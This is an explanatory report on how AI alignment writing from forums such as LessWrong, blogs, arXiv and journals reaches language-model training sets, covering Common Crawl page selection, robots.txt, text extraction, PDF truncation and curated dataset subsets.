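# Forum posts and peer-reviewed papers as sources of AI alignment text in language-model training data

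## Where alignment writing is published and how a training set is built

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, and of what happens if they do not. Since the late 2000s, people have written about it on discussion sites and blogs and in scientific venues. This report uses "forum prose" for the posts, comments and essays that discussion sites and blogs publish without formal review. Scientific venues publish papers, which other researchers may or may not have reviewed beforehand. "Alignment text" refers to both forum prose and papers.

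Forum posts and peer-reviewed papers both reach large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because those models learn largely from text on the web. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, starts from the premise that today's AI agents have been trained on a good deal of writing about AI going wrong, and that this could shape how they expect an AI to behave. Anyone who audits a training set for alignment text needs to know who writes that text, who checks it, and what happens to it before a model is trained on it.

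### The forums

The best-known forum is LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009 for readers of his blog posts on rationality, by which members mean habits of reasoning that tend to produce true beliefs and good decisions. Anyone may open an account, but moderators read every first post and first comment before it goes live. According to the new users' guide, they hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard. They move rejected submissions to a public page, with the username removed, so the text stays on the open web. New members start with a limit of three comments a day and one post a week.

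After that, readers do most of the checking by voting posts and comments up or down. Votes from well-regarded members count for more. The resulting score, called karma, affects how prominently the site shows a text, but a low score does not normally get the text removed. In May 2026, the site had nearly 46,000 public posts, about 1,900 of which had a negative score. An auditor should therefore not assume that LessWrong readers liked a given post from the site in a training set.

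The median LessWrong post is 577 words long, though some very long essays raise the average to about 1,300. The site also has about 900,000 comments, with a median length of 60 words. Many posts have nothing to do with AI. Posts about AI often use the first person, give the author's confidence as a percentage, and link to earlier posts rather than listing references as a paper would. Since 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put text that a language model wrote or heavily edited into labelled blocks, and its software rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector, including posts by established members.

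The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is much harder to get into than LessWrong. According to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, whose text dates from 2021, between 50 and 100 members can post there without review, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify. Everyone else can submit a post and wait up to three days for a decision. Posts can still be informal, and as a rule of thumb, a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is welcome. The two sites share one database, and every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong. A non-member's submission appears on LessWrong immediately, even if the Alignment Forum later rejects it. The same post can therefore have two web addresses, on sites with very different entry requirements.

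The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. It is open to anyone. A new member's first post generally stays off the front page until an administrator has checked that it is not spam and follows the site's norms, a less demanding test than a review for quality. Posts range from quick ideas to polished research, according to an older EA Forum guide. Readers vote much as they do on LessWrong, and a separate vote on whether they agree with a comment does not affect its visibility, according to the EA Forum's manual. Moderators were more lenient about machine-written text. Under the policy that the EA Forum (2026) adopted in July, a detector labels posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and readers decide whether to continue.

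### Blogs

No one has to approve a post on a personal blog. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, and the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist have both published influential alignment essays this way. These essays are usually long arguments in one person's voice. Laboratory blog posts are written by employees, and colleagues or managers may have read a draft, but an outside reader usually can't tell how carefully anyone read it. Laboratory posts can also look like scientific papers. The OpenAI post cites other work by surname and year, as a journal article would, and a classifier or reader judging by style alone could easily mistake it for a paper.

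### arXiv, conferences and journals

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository with nearly three million manuscripts, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. A paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it, is a preprint. Since 21 January 2026 a first-time author has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field; before that, an email address at a university or research institute was enough. The endorser vouches that the work belongs in the field and need not check that it is right.

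Volunteer moderators who are experts in the subject then take a quick look at the submission. They check for things like proper references, a neutral tone and original research, and they may turn away research proposals. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, if a submission seems acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes up. The vast majority pass. arXiv states explicitly that this process is not peer review.

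The screening has become stricter. *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice from arXiv's computer science section, requires review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission to arXiv. 404 Media describes a position paper as "the academic equivalent of an opinion piece". A fair amount of alignment writing fits that description, because it argues about what future systems might do and reports no experiments. An author whose essay has not been accepted elsewhere can still post it on a forum or a blog. Recent alignment text on arXiv therefore probably leans further towards experiments, though this is a guess based on the rule. CERN Courier (2026) reported that by July 2026 authors also risked a year's suspension for submitting unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist.

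Conferences and journals use formal peer review. Anyone may submit a manuscript. The organisers or editors send it to several other researchers, called referees, who judge whether the methods support the claims and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Referees seldom rerun the experiments. In machine learning, the large annual conferences, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), are more prestigious than most journals. A typical paper has an abstract, numbered sections with figures and tables, and formal citations, and its appendices are often longer than the main text.

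Authors who submit to traditional journals often wait half a year or more for publication, while a paper usually appears on arXiv within a day, as Scientific American noted. AI moves fast enough that a result can be outdated after such a delay, so most readers of an alignment paper probably read it as a preprint. There is no good count for alignment specifically, but CERN Courier says arXiv has long been the main channel for circulating papers before peer review in computer science and neighbouring fields.

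A preprint may have been peer reviewed. Authors commonly leave the arXiv copy up after a conference has accepted the work, and that copy may be the only version many people and many web crawlers open. The word "preprint" describes how a text became public, so one has to look the paper up to find out whether referees have seen it.

### One work, several documents

Forum posts and peer-reviewed papers are hard to separate in practice because the same study can appear as both. On 21 December 2025, Cam, Puria and colleagues (2025) posted *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum, and therefore also on LessWrong. They had trained language models from scratch on differing amounts of text about AI to see whether that text affects how the models behave. They asked for comments before submitting the work to ICML and promised to thank anyone who helped. The study went up on arXiv in January 2026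 under full names, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), and ICML published it at its 2026 conference. The UK's AI Security Institute, where one of the authors works, also has a page with the abstract.

The two texts differ. The forum version describes 558,897 artificial documents that the authors generated for their experiments, and the February revision of the preprint describes 14,944,632. The forum version also has a note in which the authors say they no longer stand by one of its results, about what further training does to the models, after more runs failed to support it, but the body of the post still states that result. A training set that includes the post without its notes would contain the claim but not the correction.

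Even the abstracts differ slightly. The arXiv version recommends that developers "consider pretraining for alignment alongside capabilities", while the ICML version omits "consider" and rephrases the rest. Software that looks only for exact copies would keep both, although a person would call them the same abstract.

Forum writing also influences peer-reviewed papers. Tice and colleagues write that their paper would not have come about without essays by Alex Turner, nostalgebraist, Janus and Carlsmith. They also had a language model write their test questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters. Ideas from the forums can therefore reach a model through a peer-reviewed paper. An auditor who sorts documents by web address alone will put the same research in both the forum and peer-reviewed categories, so it makes sense to record the underlying work and the version of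 each document as well as the site.

### From web page to training set

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. They measure that text in tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of longer ones. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. The median LessWrong post is roughly 770 tokens long.

Builders of training sets differ in the details and in the order of the middle steps, but the usual process goes like this:

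1. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads web pages in bulk. Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of such pages.
2. Text extraction software turns each web page or PDF into plain text and discards menus, layout and code.
3. Simple rules throw out documents that look broken or useless, for example because they are very short or repeat the same line over and over.
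4. A classifier, usually a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, scores the remaining documents, and the builders keep those that score well. Both the rules and the classifier count as quality filters.
5. Deduplication software removes identical or nearly identical copies.
6. The builders decide how much of each source to use, and often add curated subsets, collections such as arXiv papers that they chose on purpose. The result is the pretraining mix, and many developers finish with midtraining, a late stage on a smaller mix weighted towards text they judge to be of high quality.

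Tice and colleagues give an example of the last step. They pretrained each of their main models on roughly 500 billion tokens from DCLM, an open dataset of filtered web text. Midtraining added about 50 billion more: 25 billion from longer DCLM documents, 24 billion from another open dataset called ClimbMix, and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions. They did no crawling of their own, so whoever built those datasets had already determined which forum posts and papers were included. This is common, so an audit of a model often has to begin with a dataset that somebody else made.

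Document length matters in this set-up because the models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time in the first stage and 16,384 in midtraining. A median LessWrong post fits easily into the smaller window, but a conference paper would be split into pieces in the first stage, and most of them would lack the title, the authors and any mention of where the work appeared.

An audit of alignment text has to establish whether the text enters the training set, whether it survives filtering, and how often the model is trained on it. Entry depends on the crawler and the extraction software, or on a builder's decision to add a collection by hand, and forum posts and papers tend to arrive by different routes. The filtering rules and classifiers were made for web text in general, and their builders were probably not thinking about alignment. A work may appear at one address or several, deduplication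 may miss the extra copies, and the builders may repeat a favoured source several times during training.

The fourth question is what the model infers about the source. It can infer this only from source cues, which are features of a text that indicate where it comes from, such as a web address, a site name, a citation or a recognisable style. A source preference is a measured tendency of a model to accept a claim more readily because of the source attached to it. Counting documents cannot show what the model infers, because a training set might contain many peer-reviewed alignment papers whose extracted text no longer mentions a conference, along with blog posts that cite their sources like journal articles.

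## Tracing a forum or blog post through Common Crawl

Most forum posts and blog essays that end up in an open training set get there through Common Crawl. Its crawler has to discover the page's URL, select it from billions of others, check that the site allows crawling, and receive a page that contains the text. A post that fails at any of these steps can still get in through a copy on another site.

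### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl releases a new crawl roughly every month. The July 2026 crawl, which ran from 7 to 25 July, holds 2.14 billion pages, and the October crawl holds 2.16 billion. These are a small part of the addresses Common Crawl has recorded. Its internal database, CrawlDB, listed 25 billion in 2023, when Baack interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. The director told him that a crawl ten times as large would bring in more junk. Both interviewees rejected the popular idea that Common Crawl has a copy of the whole web.

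New addresses reach the database from the main crawls, from smaller crawls that look only for new pages, and from sitemaps, which are files where a site lists its own pages. To choose among them, the software starts with a score for each domain, the registered name that all of a site's addresses share. The score, called harmonic centrality, measures how few links it takes to reach the domain from other domains. Each domain that links directly adds 1, each one two links away adds 1/2, each one three links away adds 1/3, and so on. If ten domains link to a blog and a hundred others link only to those ten, the blog scores 10 + 50 = 60.

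Every page then inherits its domain's score. The software raises the score of new addresses and of those it has not visited for a while, and it fills a monthly quota from the top of the list, with no fixed minimum score. According to Baack, readers' opinions of a particular page do not affect this process, so a LessWrong post with a karma of 300 has the same starting score as one with negative karma.

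Each crawl takes only a sample of pages from a domain. The engineer estimated that about half of the addresses in a crawl had already appeared in an earlier one.

### How much of a site the crawls cover

Counting a site's pages in the latest crawl will usually understate its coverage. Common Crawl (2026) explained on its blog in July that the crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that hardly ever do. For Common Crawl's own website, the database listed many more pages as fresh enough to skip than the crawler downloaded in any single crawl. The count of these skipped pages is so far available only in a test version of a dataset called the Host Index. An old essay that nobody edits is therefore likely to be in a crawl from a few years ago but not in the newest one.

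Nobody can count the pages that a crawler has never seen, but it is possible to estimate their number from the overlap between crawls. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, borrowed the idea from ecologists, who estimate animal populations by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose a crawler downloads a random share *c* of all the pages it could reach, and later downloads another random batch of the same size. If no pages disappeared in between, a share *c* of the first batch would turn up again in the second. If only a share *α* of pages survives each year, the expected overlap between two crawls *t* years apart is:

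*c* × *α*ᵗ

They measured this overlap for every pair among 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021. Then they extended the trend back to *t* = 0, where no page has had time to disappear and the overlap equals *c*. Each crawl captured about 46% of the pages within its reach, and about 27% of pages disappeared each year.

In July 2026, three Common Crawl engineers applied a refined version to their own archive. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, used 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 and counted domains instead of pages, because Common Crawl's main controls, such as page limits and link scores, apply to whole sites. They made a second estimate from what they call the discovery curve, the number of different domains that have turned up after one crawl, after two, and so on. If all domains behaved alike, both methods would give the same *c*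 and *α*, and they clearly didn't. The results came much closer once the engineers assumed that a share *κ* of domains forms a permanent core, which every crawl reaches, while the others come and go:

overlap = *κ* + (1 − *κ*) × *c* × *α*ᵗ

In this version, *c* and *α* describe only the domains outside the core. Both methods gave a core of about 40% of domains, and the paper gives *c* as roughly 0.78. The methods still gave somewhat different values for *c*, which the engineers took as a sign that the domains outside the core are also a mixed group.

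The 0.78 figure describes how many domains a crawl reaches, and a domain can count as reached when the crawler has downloaded only a small part of it. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of LessWrong is in a typical crawl. The July paper's only estimate for individual pages is for the German university sites, which were collected by a differently designed crawler. For those pages, *c* was 0.51 and the core was 6%. There is no published figure for the share of any alignment forum's pages in Common Crawl.

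The method of selection suggests that crawls may miss forum posts and small blogs for different reasons. Plenty of other sites link to LessWrong, so its domain is very probably in the core. But its tens of thousands of posts share limited space with pages for users, topics and single comments. The February 2026 crawl contained 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million domains, according to Common Crawl, or about 57 pages per domain. A well-linked forum should get far more than that, but one crawl probably won't include all its pages, so any given post may be missing in a given month. A personal blog with forty essays would fit within the average, but if few sites link to it, a crawl can miss the whole blog.

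Several crawls together cover much more of a site than one does. If each crawl caught a random 46% of a site's pages, 54% would be missing after the first crawl, 16% after the third and 5% after the fifth. Common Crawl does not choose pages at random. It favors pages it has not yet visited, which should reduce the missing share faster, at least for pages whose URLs it already has. The builders of a training set also choose which crawls to use, so they may miss a post that appears in only one.

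### robots.txt and blocking

Before downloading anything from a site, a well-behaved crawler reads robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may visit which addresses. A site can ask Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, to stay away entirely by including the lines "User-agent: CCBot" and "Disallow: /". Common Crawl says that CCBot complies.

A crawler can ignore the file. To enforce a ban, a site has to recognise the crawler, for instance by its name or network address, and send it an error message, a puzzle meant for humans, or fake text instead of the page. Many sites leave this to a company such as Cloudflare, whose servers stand between the site and its visitors.

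In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran their own websites to test whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt. CCBot did, as did GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. More than half of the 24 crawlers on their list never visited the sites, so they could not be tested. The result for CCBot agrees with Common Crawl's own statement, so a rule against CCBot probably keeps a site out of later crawls.

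A robots.txt ban does not necessarily keep a site out of training sets. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, collected 582,281 robots.txt files from popular domains, and only 1.79% of them mentioned CCBot. In 5,880 cases, the rules for CCBot conflicted with the rules for AI companies' own crawlers. If a site blocks GPTBot but admits CCBot, OpenAI can still get its text from Common Crawl. Cui and colleagues also found text from domains that restrict AI training in FineWeb, a widely used open dataset built from Common Crawl, and they got commercial models to reproduce 382 of 2,622 test sentences from restricted sites. This doesn't show that CCBot broke any rules, because a ban doesn't remove text from earlier crawls and the same sentences may have been on other sites.

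Crawlers that gather training data are also different from the software that opens a page when a chatbot's user asks about it. The evidence on whether this software follows robots.txt is less consistent. ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's program for this purpose, followed robots.txt in tests by Liu and colleagues but ignored it in tests by Cui and colleagues. A chatbot that can quote a LessWrong post may have only just opened it, so the quotation doesn't prove that the post was in the training set.

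*Should we exclude alignment research from LLM training*, a post that asked whether the forums should start blocking AI crawlers, reports that none of the robots.txt files checked in 2024 did so. The check covered LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum, arXiv and two alignment research organisations. A companion post, *Keeping content out of AI training datasets*, points out that anyone who wants to keep their content out of training sets has to keep it out of Common Crawl.

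Since then LessWrong has blocked AI software at least once, more by accident than by policy. In *Cam's Shortform*, a page of short notes on LessWrong, Cam complained that Claude could not open articles on the site. Someone who evidently helps to run the site replied that this was a temporary fix after a bot had overwhelmed the servers the night before, that the firewall rule was already gone, and that robots.txt does not block crawlers. According to another reply, the file does exclude links to individual comments. The comments also appear under the post, so this rule should remove very little text from a training set. A block of a day or so could keep some pages out of one monthly crawl, but is unlikely to keep the whole site out of the archive.

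If anything, LessWrong has become easier for software to read. By 2026 it offered written instructions for AI agents and a simplified version of most pages in Markdown, a plain-text format. There seems to be no comparable recent statement about the EA Forum, so an auditor should check its current file.

Personal blogs are harder to generalise about, because the company that hosts or protects a site may set its crawling rules. For example, the American Meteorological Society's robots.txt file has a section managed by Cloudflare that disallows CCBot, GPTBot and ClaudeBot but permits search. A blog could have the same rules even if the blogger didn't write them. A crawler may also receive a different file from the one a browser shows. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, announced that it would show its usual robots.txt only to crawlers it trusts and give all others a version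 that forbids everything.

### What the extracted text contains

Common Crawl stores what the server sent, usually a page's HTML, in WARC files. It also publishes WET files, which contain only the plain text it extracted from the HTML. Some builders of training sets use the WET files, and others extract text from the WARC files themselves, so two datasets can contain different text from the same visit to a page.

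Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so it captures an article only if the server includes the text in the page it sends. Some servers send the complete article, while others send a nearly empty page with a JavaScript program that fetches the article once the page is open in a browser. One extracted copy of an Alignment Forum post, *Relevance of 'Harmful Intelligence' Data in Training Datasets (WebText vs. Pile)*, contains only a notice that the website needs JavaScript, the name of the forum, a login link and the title, with none of the post's argument. Other extracted forum posts are complete, and a single copy is not enough to tell how often this happens.

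The same site can even give different results to different software. The programmers of nab, a tool that fetches web pages for language models, wrote in their code that LessWrong sends such tools the article. They wrote that GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, sends only menus and other boilerplate. But some extracted copies of GreaterWrong pages do contain the text of the post, including the copy of *LessWrong is migrating hosting providers (report bugs!)*. The tool may have received a different version of the page, or the site may have changed.

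That post announced LessWrong's move to a new hosting company and a rewrite of its software. The EA Forum, which ran on the same code as LessWrong until recently, followed with its own rewrite. Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, reported on 29 June that the home page and post pages had moved to the new code. Testing how well text extracts from the EA Forum's pages in autumn 2026 may therefore not show what crawlers got from the site in 2023.

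Even when the article is there, extraction can damage it. In one plain-text copy of *Should we exclude alignment research from LLM training*, the comments come before the post with nothing separating the two, so readers' objections run straight into the author's opening. The copy has also lost both of the post's bulleted lists. It still includes the claim that "none of the below robots.txt files" rule out AI crawlers, but not the list of sites that followed. A model trained on this copy would get that claim without the sites it refers to, and no indication that several people wrote the text.

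Extracting plain text from a web page can also corrupt its formulas. Plain text doesn't preserve the position of symbols, so 2¹⁰ can turn into 210. LessWrong's Markdown version avoids this by keeping each formula in LaTeX, the notation mathematicians type, but a crawler that requests ordinary HTML doesn't get that version. If a post's argument rests on a derivation, the extracted prose may look fine while the mathematics is wrong.

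The score that readers gave a post may be missing from the extracted text. A copy of Etherington's post on an independent mirror opens with his name, the exact time of publication and "(+71)", its vote score at the time. Software that keeps only the main article would often drop such a line. This matters for the fourth question of an audit, what a model can infer about a source, because a model trained without the score lacks the information that lets the site's readers distinguish a post rated 200 from one rated −10 at a glance.

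Page length is a smaller problem. Common Crawl cut pages off after 1 MiB, about a million characters of HTML, until March 2025, when it raised the limit to 5 MiB. Few posts are long enough to be cut off, but one with several hundred comments on the same page could have exceeded the old limit, and the bottom of the page would be missing.

### Mirrors and duplicate addresses

A mirror is a site that republishes another site's pages. GreaterWrong mirrors LessWrong and the EA Forum. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so a single post can easily be on three sites. Etherington's announcement is available at no fewer than four addresses: the original on the EA Forum, a second EA Forum address that begins with "forum-bots", one on GreaterWrong and one on the independent mirror. Judging by the name, the forum set up the "forum-bots" address for automated visitors. If so, crawlers may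 find EA Forum posts there most often.

Duplicates also arise within a single site. A LessWrong address ends with a version of the post's title. The 2024 post about excluding alignment research has one address ending in "llm-training" and another ending in "ai-training" that lacks the usual "www" at the front. Links to single comments and the Markdown versions add more addresses for the same text.

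Each copy of a post gives Common Crawl another chance to capture it. Common Crawl scores domains separately, so a mirror that few sites link to will have fewer of its pages in a crawl than LessWrong. The mirror also has its own robots.txt, so if LessWrong banned CCBot, new posts could still enter the archive through GreaterWrong. Extra copies do not necessarily give a post more weight in training, since most dataset builders try to remove duplicates. But they make it more likely that at least one readable copy reaches the training data, so a popular forum post is probably less likely to be missing than an essay that exists only on its author's blog.

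### Checking one post

Common Crawl's URL Index, called the Columnar Index until 2026, lists the pages in each crawl and their locations in the archive. A reader can use it to look up a single post.

1. Write down every address the post might have. On LessWrong, a string of 17 letters and digits after "/posts/" identifies the post, and it stays the same when the title changes. GreaterWrong uses the same string. For a blog, include old domain names and versions with and without "www".
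2. Find out which crawls the training set uses. Its documentation normally lists them. Leave out those from before the post was published.
3. Search each of these crawls for each address. For forum posts, search for everything that begins with the site's name and the identifying string, not for one complete address.
4. Look at the status code of each result. A code of 200 means that the server sent a page. Codes that begin with 3 mean that it sent the crawler on to another address, which then needs a search of its own.
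5. Open the stored page. Common Crawl has a tool called warc2zip that turns its archive files into zipped files that ordinary programs can read. Search the text for a distinctive sentence from the middle of the post and another from near the end.
6. If the training set is public, search it for the same sentences. The builders may have extracted the text differently, or a filter may have removed the document.

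If the post is missing from every crawl, the site's robots.txt file from that time may explain why. Common Crawl archives these files too, and Liu and colleagues used them to track how popular sites changed their rules. Common Crawl's web statistics also show how a domain's link score has changed, which can help explain why a small blog is missing.

The most misleading result is a capture that lacks the post's text. The Alignment Forum page that contained only a JavaScript notice would have looked like a successful capture in an index, because the server did send a page. If a stored page is much smaller than others from the same site, its text may be missing, but the only way to be sure is to open it.

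A post may be in Common Crawl even if a search for one address finds nothing. It may be stored under an earlier title, under a mirror's address, or in a crawl from two years before. The stored text may also differ from the current version, because the author may have edited the post after the crawl.

Even a thorough search covers only Common Crawl. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, as Baack notes, and do not publish an index of what they collect. Finding the post in Common Crawl shows that one of these companies could have got it there, but its absence is very weak evidence that the company never collected it.

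## Tracing papers and the collections added on purpose

Papers and forum posts can both enter a training set through a web crawl. Dataset builders also download papers in bulk from repositories, which they rarely do for alignment forums. A training set can therefore contain several copies of one paper, each missing different parts.

### The copies on arXiv

An alignment paper submitted to arXiv as LaTeX in June 2024 has an abstract page, a PDF and the LaTeX files. It probably also has an HTML version, which arXiv has produced for most new LaTeX papers since December 2023. A web crawler can pick up the abstract page, the HTML and the PDF, while bulk downloads often use the LaTeX.

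The abstract page lists the title, authors and subject category, and often a note such as "Accepted at ICML", but it has only a summary of the paper. The HTML version has the full text, although plain-text extraction can scramble its formulas, as it can on forum pages. A reader can check whether Common Crawl captured the paper by searching its URL Index for the arXiv number after "/abs/", "/html/" and "/pdf/".

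Some dataset builders collect abstracts separately from full papers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of only public domain and openly licensed text, which includes the abstracts of 2.54 million arXiv papers but the full text of only 321,336. The abstracts take up 2.4 GB, or about 950 characters each, which leaves little room for anything else, so they probably don't include the authors' names. The full papers average about 65,000 characters. For most arXiv papers, the collection would therefore contain the main claims but not the experiments or the limitations section, unless another copy of the paper got in.

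LaTeX is the best format for mathematics because it keeps each formula as the author typed it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason for using arXiv's LaTeX files. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training data along with its models. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* page confirms that the arXiv files come from an older dataset called RedPajama.

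RedPajama's builders removed each paper's preamble and bibliography. The preamble is the block of commands at the top of a LaTeX file that loads a conference's template and often includes the title and authors' names. Without a bibliography, a citation may survive only as a label like "smith2022". The remaining training text includes the argument and the mathematics, but often few clues about who wrote the paper or where it appeared.

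The Common Pile's builders converted the LaTeX to HTML and then to plain text, so formulas could be damaged at either step. They included only papers with suitable licences (explained at the end of this section).

RedPajama's copy of arXiv also stops in April 2023, so the June 2024 paper can't be in Olmo 3's LaTeX collection. Its PDF or web pages could still be in the training data, because Ai2's PDF and main web collections run to December 2024. An auditor who searched only the part labelled "arXiv" would find no alignment papers later than April 2023 and might wrongly conclude that the model had seen none.

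### Getting text out of a PDF

A PDF consists of drawing instructions, such as where to put each letter and line. It usually doesn't record which letters form a heading or which column comes first, so software has to work that out. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did this for a collection of about 3 trillion tokens from PDFs in Common Crawl.

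Many of those PDFs were incomplete because Common Crawl used to truncate files at 1 MiB, and PDFs with images and embedded fonts often exceeded that limit. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the effect on 7.9 million PDFs that came from a 2021 crawl and have complete copies. The limit had truncated 23% of the files, and these contained 63% of the text because longer documents tend to be larger files.

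Losing the end of a PDF can make the whole file unreadable, because the index of page locations is normally stored there. Foppiano cut the complete files at 1 MiB and tried two common extraction programs on them. One could not open 97% of the shortened files and recovered 1.4% of their text. The other rebuilt the index and opened nearly all of them, but 72% yielded no text, and it recovered 11.4% overall. By this estimate, 55% to 62% of all the text in the collection could not be extracted. A log that counts only successfully opened files would not show most of the second program's failures.

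The current limit of 5 MiB would still affect 6% of the files and 30% of the text. Foppiano calculated this from the 2021 files, so the figures for a recent crawl may differ.

These numbers cover all kinds of PDFs, and Foppiano gives no separate figure for arXiv. A paper with mostly words and formulas often fits within 1 MiB, but one with dozens of plots or screenshots may not, so the old limit probably removed more experimental alignment papers than theoretical ones.

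Builders can avoid the problem by downloading the complete files again. Hugging Face tried this for 303 million PDFs and ended up with 137 million usable ones. It had much less success with older crawls, because many of the links no longer worked. arXiv's addresses rarely change, so its papers should be easier to recover than copies on a researcher's old university page. For Olmo 3, Ai2 instead collected 238 million PDFs with its own crawler, starting from academic sites and paper repositories.

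Ai2 then extracted the text with optical character recognition (OCR), using a model that generates text from an image of each page. According to Hugging Face, this kind of OCR is the best method for handling tables, formulas and reading order. It can also produce names, tables or entire pages that aren't in the original, and these mistakes are hard to detect because the text looks normal. An auditor should check a surprising sentence from an OCR copy against the original paper before relying on it.

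Running OCR on every file would have cost Hugging Face too much, so it trained a classifier to pick out the files that needed it, mainly scans. A typical arXiv PDF already contains its text, so it would normally go through Docling, a program that is cheaper to run. Tables often came out with misaligned columns or missing headers, and charts left stray axis labels in the text. Hugging Face repaired the worst tables and removed many of the labels. Models trained with all tables removed scored slightly better, but few of the test questions required reading a table.

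Ai2's cleaning rules can also remove or alter papers. Ettinger and colleagues dropped documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, which could exclude a paper with a very long appendix of results. They also removed URL references, so a paper's citation of a LessWrong post may keep the post's author and title but lose the site's address. The filter for personal information does not remove papers for including authors' names and workplaces, because it takes the type of document into account and research papers are meant for the public.

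A PDF may also show where a paper appeared. arXiv prints its own name, the paper's number and the date along the margin of the first page, and a conference's version often names the conference on that page. The extraction software determines whether the extracted text includes these details. The web address is less likely to reach the model, because datasets usually store it separately from the text. For example, a sample record published by Hugging Face has separate fields for the text, the URL and the name of the crawl.

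### Journal articles and paywalls

A crawler can collect an open-access journal article in full, usually with the journal's name. If the article is behind a paywall, the crawler will often get only a page with the title, authors, journal and abstract. A model trained on that page could learn that a respected journal published a claim without learning the argument for it.

Many authors also put a free copy in a repository such as arXiv or PhilArchive, which specialises in philosophy. The copy is often the manuscript from before typesetting, so it contains the argument but may not name the journal. A training set may therefore contain a paper's argument in one document and the sign that it was peer reviewed in another, with only a similar title to connect them.

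The large machine-learning conferences publish their papers free online, so paywalls are probably a bigger problem for alignment writing in philosophy, law and policy journals.

Crawlers can sometimes get text from behind a paywall. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had captured paywalled articles. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor and then run a program in the browser that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that program, so it keeps the whole text. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes Reisner's estimate that the archive has millions of such articles, from publications including The New York Times, The Economist and The Atlantic itself.

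Common Crawl disputed the report. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its executive director, Skrenta (2025), called several of the report's claims false and misleading, including the accusation that the organisation had lied to publishers. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, The New York Times asked in July 2023 for its articles to be removed, but Reisner still found many of them in the archive. Common Crawl said that it had made the requested changes as far as was technically possible. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an article is gone because its publisher asked for its removal.

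There seems to be no comparable finding for academic journals. The method works only if the server sends the full text to people who haven't paid. Journal publishers generally check for a subscription before sending the PDF, and PDF Association's *New large-scale PDF corpus now publicly available* notes that crawlers cannot reach files behind logins. Some journals might hide their HTML articles the way news sites do, so a few captures are worth checking. Ai2's crawler for Olmo 3 did not bypass paywalls, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

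### Which collections include papers or forums

Dataset builders supplement web pages with curated subsets, which have included papers for years. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released The Pile in 2020 with text from 22 sources, including arXiv and PhilPapers, an index of philosophy. RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama models, followed in 2023. Dolma, the dataset behind Ai2's first OLMo models, includes peS2o, a collection of roughly 40 million open-access papers.

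Most of these datasets include some kind of forum, but none has a subset for LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum.

| Collection | Size | Subsets of papers | Subsets of forum text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2020) | 825 GiB | arXiv, PubMed Central, PhilPapers | Stack Exchange, Hacker News, Ubuntu chat logs |
| RedPajama (2023) | 1.2 trillion tokens | arXiv | Stack Exchange |
| Dolma (2024) | 3 trillion tokens | peS2o | Reddit |
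| Common Pile (2025) | 7.6 TB | arXiv, peS2o, PubMed Central | Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions, Ubuntu chat logs |
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix (2025) | 5.9 trillion tokens | Science PDFs, arXiv | None |
| Olmo 3 midtraining mix (2025) | 100 billion tokens | Science PDFs | Quiz questions based on Reddit |
| FinePDFs (2025) | 3 trillion tokens | None, but papers are among the PDFs | None |

A short description of a dataset can leave out an entire source. The datasheet in *Dolma* (2024) lists web pages, academic papers, code, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and old books, but omits Reddit, which supplied about 80 billion tokens. The table of sources, part of which also appears in *OLMo* (2024), is a better place to check.

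By Olmo 3, Ai2 had replaced peS2o with PDFs it had crawled itself. These make up 13.6% of the pretraining mix, and arXiv's LaTeX files add 0.86%. Web pages from Common Crawl account for 76.1%, according to *OLMo 3 Pretraining*, a set of online notes on the models. Any LessWrong posts in the mix are most likely among those web pages, where they had to pass the same quality filters as the rest of the web, while papers were processed separately under different rules.

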